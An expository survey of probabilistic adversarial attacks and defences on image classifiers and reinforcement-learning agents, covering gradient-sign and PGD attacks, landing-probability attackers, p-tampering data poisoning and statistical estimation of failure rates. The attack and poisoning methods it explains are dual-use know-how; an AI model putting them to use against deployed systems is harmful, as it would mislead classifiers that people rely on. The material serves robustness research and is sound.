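# Probabilistic adversarial attacks and probabilistic adversarial training

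## Worst-case attacks and what a probability of success can mean

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. For example, a change to a photograph's pixels too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier that had labelled it correctly give it a wrong label with high confidence. In the standard version of the problem, the attack succeeds if any change within a size limit produces an error, however rare such changes are. Probabilistic versions instead assign a probability to success. The change may be random noise, a capable attacker may succeed only sometimes, or the model's output may itself be random. Probabilistic adversarial training is a family of defences that train a model to make one of these probabilities low.

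Models that come closer to meeting the demanding worst-case standard tend to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security, where someone is actively looking for an error, and probabilistic robustness to safety, where an engineer needs to keep the failure rate below an acceptable level.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

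A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training normally uses a smooth substitute, cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The standard risk is the average loss over the whole data distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(\theta,x,y)]$. Ordinary training tries to make this risk small by minimising the average loss over a finite set of examples.

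A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, and the budget ε limits its size. All the perturbations within the budget form a norm ball, $\{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$, whose shape depends on the norm. Under the max norm, which most of the image experiments use, no pixel may change by more than ε. An adversarial example is a perturbed input x + δ, with δ inside the ball, that the model gets wrong. A model is worst-case robust at x if no perturbation in the ball produces an adversarial example.

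*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses just a linear model to explain why a tiny budget can be enough to break a good classifier. Suppose the model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixels by a weight and adding the results. A perturbation that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each pixel contributes very little, but the contributions all have the same sign, so they add up. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel. When the weights are all the same size, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is then only εm√n. For the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, n is 784 and √n is 28, so the worst perturbation shifts the score by 28 standard deviations, and in practice random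 noise would never produce it.

An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to search for a perturbation at random. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step that shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign: δ = ε sign(∇ₓL). With ε = 0.25 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, this fast gradient sign method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

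Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of the single large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The search starts at a random point in the ball around x. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back into the ball by clipping any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget:

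$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection. After a fixed number of steps the attack has succeeded if the model misclassifies the final point.

PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, so accuracy under PGD can overstate worst-case robustness but can't understate it. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, which suggests that another restart would rarely find a much higher loss. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

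### Training on the worst case, and training on noise

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, PGD looks for the perturbations that most increase the current model's loss, and the training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. Noise augmentation uses less compute because it draws perturbations at random from some distribution r and lowers the average loss over them. The two objectives differ only in that adversarial training takes the maximum loss over perturbations, while noise augmentation takes the average.

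$$\text{adversarial training:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$$\text{noise augmentation:}\quad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Unlike the averaged form, the min-max form bounds the loss for every allowed perturbation of an input. If the inner maximum is small, no attack within the budget can do much. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, so the bound is only as reliable as the search. Danskin's theorem, which justifies training on the maximiser, also assumes a smoothness that ordinary neural networks lack. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

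They tested the loss of accuracy mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. (CIFAR-100, also common in this literature, has images of the same size in a hundred classes.) The budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and training used seven PGD steps of size 2. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training gave 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, again found a loss of clean accuracy across the common forms of adversarial training.

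In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compared the three kinds of training on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured accuracy on clean images, on 100 uniformly random perturbations of each image, and under PGD attack.

| Training method | Clean images | Random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
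| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

The choice of standard matters a great deal because, as the top row shows, the same network is correct on 91% of random perturbations but only about 1% of attacked images. Noise augmentation barely changed either figure. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised accuracy against PGD by 46 points. Random noise then reduced the network's accuracy by only 0.23 points, compared with 3.07 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network still classifies more noisy images correctly because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

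Goodfellow and colleagues had also found on MNIST that training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Networks trained on random noise of the full budget still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of gradient-sign examples, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. The linear model explains this result, because random noise has, on average, no component along the weights, so most noisy training examples are no harder than the clean ones. They described adversarial training as a way to pick out the few noisy points that are hard to classify. The evidence on training with noise to resist noise itself is less one-sided than the table suggests. Zhao's survey credits *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) with showing, by experiment and by theory, that adding randomly perturbed inputs to training reduces errors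 under random perturbation.

### Four readings of "succeeds with probability p"

An attack budget might permit exactly 100 perturbations, all equally likely, of an image that a model classifies correctly. If five of them cause a misclassification, the model is not robust at that image by the worst-case standard, because one is enough. The result would be the same if 99 did.

The plainest probabilistic reading counts. Draw one perturbation from the distribution r, and let the success probability be

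$$P = \Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

where f is the classifier. Here P = 5%, and the probabilistic robustness, 1 − P, is 95%. Webb and colleagues introduced this measure in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). It holds more information than a yes-or-no check, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* points out: P is zero when r can produce no adversarial example, and otherwise it gives the chance of meeting one. But P describes a model together with a distribution. If r put half its weight on the five bad perturbations, P would be 50% for the same model and the same image. And an attacker who can search for those five has no reason to draw from r at all, so a low P is little comfort against him. It is a good deal more useful if the perturbations come from a noisy sensor and r is a fair description of the noise.

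Papers also define errors differently. Zhao counts a perturbation as harmful if it changes the model's answer from the one it gave on the clean image, whereas Robey and colleagues compare the answer with the true label. If the model gives the same wrong answer on the clean image and under every perturbation, P is 0% by Zhao's definition and 100% by Robey and colleagues' definition. The definition of P above uses the true label.

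A tolerance ρ converts P into a yes-or-no verdict, in which the input counts as attacked only if P exceeds ρ. The model in the example is therefore robust at ρ = 10% but not at ρ = 1%. Robey and colleagues call this "probabilistic robustness", but other papers use the same term for 1 − P. The verdict itself is deterministic. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write both the worst-case attack and the thresholded one as a "deterministic attack function", which returns 1 if the adversary can attack the point and 0 if not. (Their symbol for the tolerance is p.) Setting ρ = 0 gives the worst-case verdict in the toy example, because every perturbation has a 1% chance. It may not do so in a continuous ball, where a single isolated adversarial example has probability zero and so doesn't raise P above 0. For a graded loss, the analogue of the threshold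 is the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest loss level that at most a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed. Training usually uses conditional value at risk, a related quantity that is more tractable.

*PROVEN* (2018) extends existing worst-case robustness proofs to random noise. Allowing even a small risk of failure considerably increases the perturbation size it can certify.

Chance can also decide whether the attacker acts at all. Suppose a worst-case attacker gets to alter the input with landing probability q, and otherwise the model sees the clean image. The expected loss is then

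$$(1-q)\,L(\theta,x,y) + q\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

With q = 20%, the attacker in the example gets to act 20% of the time and always picks one of the five bad perturbations, so the expected error is 20%. It would be the same with one bad perturbation or ninety. The training objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used has this form, but with the gradient-sign step in place of the exact maximum. It weights the clean and attacked losses equally, which corresponds to q = 50%. They chose the mixture to improve training and did not present it as a model of an attacker who acts only some of the time.

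So far the model has always given the same answer to the same input. Large language models usually choose words by weighted random draws, so their answers vary. Some defences also add randomness on purpose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes one such defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that elicit objectionable content from a language model. When a model is random, even a fixed attack on a fixed input has a probability of success. If each of the five bad perturbations in the example instead fools the model on 40% of calls, and the other 95 never do, a random perturbation succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who has found one of the five succeeds 40% of the time with one attempt and 64% of the time with two, if the calls are independent.

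Knowing that a procedure uses randomness doesn't tell us which of these probabilities, if any, its result describes. PGD starts from a random point but searches for a worst case. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses "probabilistic adversarial attack" for a method that samples adversarial examples from a distribution weighted towards errors. The sampling is part of the attacker's search, so the samples' success rate is not P under ordinary noise. Randomised smoothing averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input, but it certifies that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius.

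## A worst-case attacker who gets to act only some of the time

An attacker may know which perturbation breaks a model but be unable to use it every time. For example, he may control only one of five cameras that feed a classifier, or reach only a fraction of the messages passing through a filter. The landing probability q is the chance that he gets to act.

Under the 0-1 loss, the expected error takes a simple form. If the model gets an input wrong without any attack, it errs whether or not the attacker acts, because making no change is one of the allowed perturbations. If the model gets the clean input right but some allowed perturbation breaks it, it errs with probability q. If no allowed perturbation breaks it, it never errs. The standard risk, SR, is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The adversarial risk, AR, is the average worst-case loss, so it also counts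 the inputs that only an attack breaks. The risk at landing probability q is therefore

$$R_q = (1-q)\,\mathrm{SR} + q\,\mathrm{AR} = \mathrm{SR} + q\,(\mathrm{AR}-\mathrm{SR})$$

The risk rises linearly from SR at q = 0 to AR at q = 1, and the slope is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies only under attack. A model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack are therefore enough to calculate the risk for any q. The formula assumes that the attacker is no more likely to reach a vulnerable input than any other.

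### Which model is better at a given q

Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and attacked losses equally in their mixed training objective. This was an initial guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other weights. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84% and also reduced the error under attack, so it gave the better network at every q.

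On CIFAR-10 there is a real trade-off. The clean and PGD accuracies that Robey and colleagues reported in 2022 for ordinary and adversarial training give these expected accuracies, in per cent, at landing probability q:

$$\text{ordinary: } 94.38 - 93.13\,q \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } 84.38 - 37.31\,q$$

The lines cross where 10.00 = 55.82q, at q ≈ 17.9%. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only when q is above this value.

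| Landing probability q | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| 5% | 89.7% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 65.7% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 47.1% |

These are historical figures, and the 18% break-even point depends on the dataset and the strength of the attack. The same calculation on Robey and colleagues' results gives about 7% for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and about 0.2% for MNIST, where adversarial training barely reduced clean accuracy. If a better search than PGD lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack to 0% and 40%, the break-even point would rise to 20%.

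The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. An error an attacker has chosen may well do more damage than an accidental one. If it does ten times as much damage, the CIFAR-10 break-even point falls to about 2%.

A developer who knows q could instead train a network on the mixed objective, with weight q on the attacked loss. In principle, it would do at least as well at that q as either of these two networks. The developer would have to check that it does, because neither the search for the worst perturbation nor the training is exact.

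### An adversary who sometimes takes the controls

Unlike a classifier's answers, a robot's actions affect what it encounters next, so an occasional attack can have lasting consequences. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with each later step discounted by a further factor γ, slightly below 1. This setting is called a Markov decision process.

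Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, added an adversary who takes over at each step with a fixed probability. (They write α for this probability, which is q here.) If the adversary's policy is π̄, the actions that the robot actually carries out follow the mixture

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = (1-q)\,\pi(a\mid s) + q\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

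The adversary can choose any action the agent could have chosen. The value of the agent's policy is the lowest expected return any adversary can force, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

Even a small q can change the best plan. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by taking ten steps along a ledge, for 10 points, or a longer path away from the ledge, for 8 points. A single hostile action on the ledge makes the robot fall and score nothing, but hostile actions on the longer path do no harm. The robot survives the ledge with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, so, ignoring discounting, the longer path is better once q exceeds about 2.2%.

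The mathematics is simpler than in most two-player games because only one player's action takes effect at each step. The optimal value of a state s splits into two separate parts:

$$v^*(s) = (1-q)\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v^*(s')\big] + q\min_b\big[r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v^*(s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state. The agent can pick the best action in the left-hand bracket without guessing what the adversary would do at the same step, so it never needs to randomise. The threat affects the agent's choice through v*, which is lower for states where a single hostile action would do a lot of harm, so the robot keeps away from the ledge.

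Tessler and colleagues compared this with a second model, in which the adversary always acts but only shifts the agent's action. The robot carries out (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's choice, b is the adversary's, and α is now a weight rather than a probability. The separation disappears, and the agent may have to randomise. Their counterexample has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. With α = 0.1, an agent that always plays 1 gets 0.64, because the adversary plays −1. An agent that flips a fair coin between 1 and −1 gets at least 0.81 on average.

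They solve the occasional-takeover problem by alternating two steps. The first fixes the adversary's policy and computes the agent's best response, which is an ordinary decision problem. The second changes the adversary's policy so that, in each state, it takes the action that minimises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Each round multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most γ. A softer version moves the adversary only a fraction η of the way to its new policy each round, which changes this bound to 1 − η + γη. This version is slower, but they expected it to be less sensitive to errors.

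Tessler and colleagues' method for neural networks lacks the guarantee. It adds an adversary network to DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the return they lead to. During training, the robot carries out the adversary's action with probability q. The agent's network learns to raise the critic's estimate, while the adversary's learns to lower it.

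They tuned the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with q set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. They ran each configuration with five random seeds and tested each final policy over 100 episodes, with no adversary but with body masses not used in training. Values of q between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. They then fixed q at 0.1, with ten agent updates for each adversary update, and tested the method on other simulated robots, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or changing the masses. Policies trained with an adversary beat ordinary DDPG in most of these environments, often even when nothing disturbed the robot.

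This is decent evidence that the policy resists random disturbances and tolerates an inaccurate simulator. It is much weaker evidence that the policy resists an adversary, because these tests didn't set a new adversary against the finished policy. Tessler and colleagues chose q = 0.1 for its performance on Hopper, so it doesn't estimate how often anything interferes with a real robot. On InvertedPendulum, where the task is to balance a pole, the method did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggested that settings tuned on Hopper may not transfer, and that too strong an adversary can stop the agent from ever learning to balance.

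Two further experiments make the source of the improvement less clear. The improvement did not appear when the agent trained for the same robust objective but the adversary never interfered with the robot's actions, so some of the benefit may come from the unusual situations that the adversary creates during training. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made the results worse, although in theory the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference.

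Several later papers keep the definition. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) lets the adversary take control with probability at most q. The worst case is unchanged, because an adversary who takes control more often than it needs to can copy the agent's action. Two papers on keeping drones apart under attack, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) and *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), restate the 2019 model, and the second includes it among its benchmark algorithms. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead has the adversary add a bounded perturbation to every action.

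A single number q is easier to specify than the whole set of possible environments that older robust methods require. Tessler and colleagues showed that q implicitly defines such a set, and they acknowledged that the method therefore can't represent every kind of worst-case disturbance.

### Tampering with a random share of the training data

An attacker can also act before the model is trained, by changing the training data. In 1985 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of "malicious noise", in which an adversary can replace each training example independently with probability p and may give the replacement a wrong label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied an attacker whose replacements must have correct labels. Their p is again the landing probability, written q below.

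Training examples arrive one at a time from a distribution D. With probability 1 − q, an example stays as it is. With probability q, the attacker sees it and all earlier examples, but not later ones, and may replace it with any other example that D could have produced. Because every label is correct, he can always claim that the data came from D. He could submit the same example over and over, which leaves the learner with less information than the size of its dataset suggests.

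In the targeted version, the attacker has one test example in mind and wants the finished model to get it wrong. Let f be the expected loss on that example after training on a given dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over honest random datasets, f has mean μ and variance ν. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that, for any learner, some attacker can raise the mean loss to at least

$$\mu + \frac{q\,\nu}{1-q(1-\mu)} - \xi$$

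where ξ is an approximation error that he can make as small as he likes with more computation. The variance appears because an attacker can't influence a learner whose answer never depends on the data.

For a deterministic learner with 0-1 loss, ν = μ(1 − μ), and the bound without ξ simplifies to μ/(1 − q(1 − μ)). If 10% of honest datasets produce a model that gets the test example wrong, the best attacker can raise this to at least 12.2% when q = 20% and at least 18.2% when q = 50%. When μ is very small, the guaranteed increase is a factor of about 1/(1 − q). The attacker may do far more damage than this to a particular learner.

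For each candidate replacement, the attacker simulates many honest continuations of the dataset to estimate the average final loss. He then favours candidates that raise this average. Even an attacker who can only keep an example or redraw it at random can, for example, raise the 10% to at least 14.3% when q = 50%.

An attacker who isn't targeting a particular test example is much less dangerous. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that a problem learnable from honest data remains learnable for any constant q below 1, provided some rule available to the learner fits the true labels perfectly. The untouched examples are still a fair random sample, so the learner only needs more data.

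This changes if the attacker chooses which examples to alter. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on a type of input that makes up 5% of the data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, only about 50 are useful for deciding between the rules. An attacker who reaches each example with probability 10% can remove about five of those 50. An attacker who may alter any 100 examples after seeing them also tampers with about 10% of the data, but can remove all 50, so no learner can tell which rule is right. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that learning can fail against the attacker who chooses after seeing each example, even though every label remains correct.

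Recent theory uses both kinds of limit. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models an attack that poisons each sample independently with a fixed probability, though in its worked construction the poisoned samples come from a fixed random recipe, not an adaptive attacker. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a budget and knows the test example. Its motivating case is a company that plants fake likes and comments to promote its content to chosen users of a social network.

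### Who sets the landing probability

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction between noise and poisoning. Under noise, a random process determines where an adversary may tamper, whereas under poisoning he picks the points himself, within a budget set in advance. q is a property of the world only under noise, when something outside the attacker's control determines when he can act, regardless of which inputs are vulnerable. This may be true of a sudden push on a robot, but not of a person deciding which images to submit to a classifier.

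An attacker who selects which images to alter can reverse the choice between the two CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose the attacker still alters only a share q of the images, but can tell which ones an attack would break and alters only those. Each alteration then causes an additional error until no breakable images remain. At q = 30%, accuracy falls to 64.4% for the ordinary network and 54.4% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 66.4% and 73.2% under random targeting. Adversarial training helps against random targeting because many of the attacks fail, and an attacker who selects targets avoids those failures. The break-even point, above which the adversarially trained network is more accurate, rises from q = 18% to about 47%.

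An attacker may also be able to raise q. In Bitcoin, a participant's chance of adding the next block to the shared ledger is roughly its share of the network's computing power. Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman studied an attacker who uses such a share to bias random numbers drawn from the ledger. His q depends on the hardware he has, so he can raise it by buying more. In other settings, it may be enough to try repeatedly, since k independent attempts give at least one opening with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 5%, 14 attempts make an opening more likely than not.

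A low rate of past attacks is therefore a poor estimate of q if attackers respond to incentives. The rate may be low because the current model is hard to attack, and a more accurate but more fragile replacement would make attacks more worthwhile. If attackers can easily adapt in this way, it is safer to plan around the accuracy at q = 1.

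## Estimating how often a random perturbation fools a network

Noise from a camera's sensor doesn't adapt to the model it disturbs, so the success probability P under such noise is the model's failure rate. P is easy to measure when it is 5%, but a safety engineer may need to know whether it is above or below one in a million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, by Stefan Webb, Tom Rainforth, Yee Whye Teh and M. Pawan Kumar, introduced P as a measure of robustness and gave a method for estimating such small probabilities. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights or gradients.

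### From a yes-or-no answer to a margin

A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class i and returns the class with the highest score. Webb and colleagues measured how close a perturbed input x′ comes to an error by its margin:

$$s(x') = \max_{i\neq c}\,\big[z_i(x') - z_c(x')\big]$$

Here c is the label that the model gives the clean input. If class c scores 9 and its closest rival scores 4, the margin is −5. The perturbation fools the model when s ≥ 0, because another class has then caught up with c. For an input that the model classifies correctly, c is the true label, and the success probability is

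$$P = \Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[s(x+\delta)\ge 0\big] = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x+\delta)\ge 0\}\; r(\delta)\,d\delta$$

The integral adds up the probability of all the perturbations that cause an error. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. The same approach works for other kinds of failure if some function s measures how close the network is to failing. Webb and colleagues' examples include a network that steers an unmanned aircraft, where s ≥ 0 means that the network's decision would cause a collision.

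### Why plain sampling needs too many draws

The obvious way to estimate P is to draw N random perturbations and calculate the share that fool the model. The chance that none of N independent draws fool it is (1 − P)ᴺ, or about e^(−NP) when P is small, and this falls to 5% when NP is about 3. N draws without an error therefore show only that P is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that P is below 1% takes about 300 such draws, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

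Estimating P takes even more draws than bounding it. With N draws, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(NP), so measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million draws per image.

### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Kahn and Harris used multilevel splitting in 1951 to estimate the transmission of particles. The idea is that some draws come closer to an error than others, and the closest ones are a good place to look for draws that come closer still. Webb and colleagues adapted a later version that chooses its own levels. For noise that is uniform in a ball, it works like this:

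1. Draw N perturbations and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level L that the top 10% of the margins reach. If L comes out above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate of P, which starts at 1, by the share of perturbations that reach L.
4. If L is 0, stop. Otherwise discard the perturbations below L and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy M times. Each move proposes a small random change and accepts it only if the result is still inside the ball and still reaches L. Then return to step 2.

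The moves in step 5 form a Markov chain that spreads the copies out. After enough moves, the copies resemble fresh draws from the noise distribution, restricted to perturbations that reach L.

Suppose, for example, that the margin follows a normal distribution under noise, and that an error requires a margin 4.75 standard deviations above the average. With perfect sampling, the algorithm would go through six levels.

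| Round | Level (standard deviations above the average margin) | Share that reaches it | Running estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

With N = 1,000, each round estimates a probability of 10% from 1,000 samples, which is easy. With 1,000 plain draws, the chance of seeing even one error would be about 0.1%.

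How many evaluations splitting saves depends on how rare the error is. Webb and colleagues often used 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves, or about 10 million network evaluations per level. For a probability of one in a million, splitting then needs around 60 million evaluations, not much better than the 100 million that plain sampling needs for 10% accuracy. But each time the probability falls by another factor of ten, splitting needs only one more level, while plain sampling needs ten times as many evaluations. At one in a trillion, splitting needs roughly 120 million evaluations and plain sampling needs 100 trillion.

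If the model has no adversarial examples in the ball, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stopped the algorithm and reported zero once the running estimate fell below a chosen threshold, P_min. The estimate can only go down, so it would not have risen back above P_min. A positive result proves that adversarial examples exist, because the algorithm has found perturbations that fool the model, but a result of zero doesn't prove that there are none.

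### Comparison with formal verification

The first test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which proves whether any input in a given region breaks a given rule. Of the 500 rules to check in its dataset, 172 have at least one violation and 328 have none.

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling, using ten billion plain draws per rule. Both methods correctly estimated a violation probability of zero for the 328 rules without violations. Splitting found a violation of each of the other 172 rules, while plain sampling found none for eight of them, whose violation probabilities are therefore probably below about 3 in ten billion. For the more common violations, where plain sampling is reliable, the two methods gave matching estimates. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per run,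 while plain sampling took about 3 minutes.

Keeping 25% or 50% of the samples each round instead of 10% biased the estimates for the rarest violations, although it should reduce the random variation between runs. With these larger shares, the estimates also depended much more on the number of Markov moves.

Formal verification was infeasible for the larger image classifiers, so Webb and colleagues could check splitting only against plain sampling, at perturbation budgets large enough for errors to be fairly common. The two methods' estimates agreed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-100 network, which had about two million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain draws. CIFAR-10 needed more Markov moves than MNIST for similar accuracy because its images have about four times as many input values.

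They also used splitting to track an MNIST network's robustness as it was trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a proved upper limit on the worst-case loss. The training used a budget of 0.1, on pixels from 0 to 1. On 50 test images, robustness to noise improved at a budget of 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to worsen after about 20 passes through the training data. Wong and Kolter's own proof method ran out of memory at both of these budgets, and even at 0.1 early in training.

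At the 0.1 budget, counting the images proved robust underestimates the number of robust images, because a proof can fail on a robust image, while counting the images for which splitting gives an estimate of zero overestimates it, because splitting can miss adversarial examples. Webb and colleagues set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in this experiment. They acknowledged that even a probability that small doesn't rule out an adversarial example that an attacker could find.

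Splitting also relies on the margin to guide samples towards the errors. Suppose the only errors lie in a small pocket and the margins around it are strongly negative. The early rounds will probably discard any samples near the pocket, and the remaining samples will gather elsewhere. Repeated runs could then give very similar estimates that are all much too low. The collision experiment is good evidence that this didn't happen on a network with six inputs, but there is no equivalent check for rare errors on the image classifiers.

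### Proving a limit on the failure rate

A proof avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the errors. In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues started from existing worst-case verification software, which finds, for each rival class, a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds class c's lead over that rival anywhere in the ball. If the function stays above zero, the rival can't win. Let A be the function's weights and μ its value at the clean input.

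As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the worst pixel changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. A worst-case proof needs μ > ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. If each pixel instead moves independently, by a symmetric random amount of at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random variables, gives

$$\Pr[\text{the rival wins}] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|A\|_2^2}\right)$$

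where ‖A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. To guarantee that the rival loses under 99.99% of the noise, it is enough that μ ≥ 4.29 ε‖A‖₂. With 784 weights of equal size, ‖A‖₁ is 28 times ‖A‖₂, so the same linear function would allow a noise budget about 6.5 times the worst-case budget.

The actual improvements were much smaller. These are the largest budgets that Weng and colleagues could prove for some of their networks, averaged over ten images:

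| Network | Every perturbation | 99.99% of noise | 5% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The gain falls from 76% on the first network to 11% on the last, probably because the linear function has to hold throughout the ball and becomes less accurate as the ball grows, especially in deep networks. Rare bad draws don't limit the budget, since reducing the requirement from 99.99% of the noise to 5% barely increases it (right-hand column). The budgets therefore reflect the limits of the proof more than how much noise the networks can tolerate.

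The guarantee also covers only one rival class at a time. With ten classes, the nine failure probabilities add up to at most 0.09%, instead of 0.01%. Independent pixel noise is also a strong assumption, since a change in lighting affects neighbouring pixels together.

*PROVEN* includes a version for Gaussian noise that allows correlation between pixels, but its results are approximations rather than proofs, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and can leave the ball in which the linear function is valid. Weng and colleagues limited each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the budget, which keeps that pixel inside the ball 99.7% of the time. If the 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary independently at this limit, all of them stay inside only about 12% of the time.

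### Testing against a tolerance

An engineer may only need to know whether P is below a tolerance ρ. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a statistical test of this in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, where they write p_c for ρ. The user chooses ρ and an error level α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a model whose P is above ρ.

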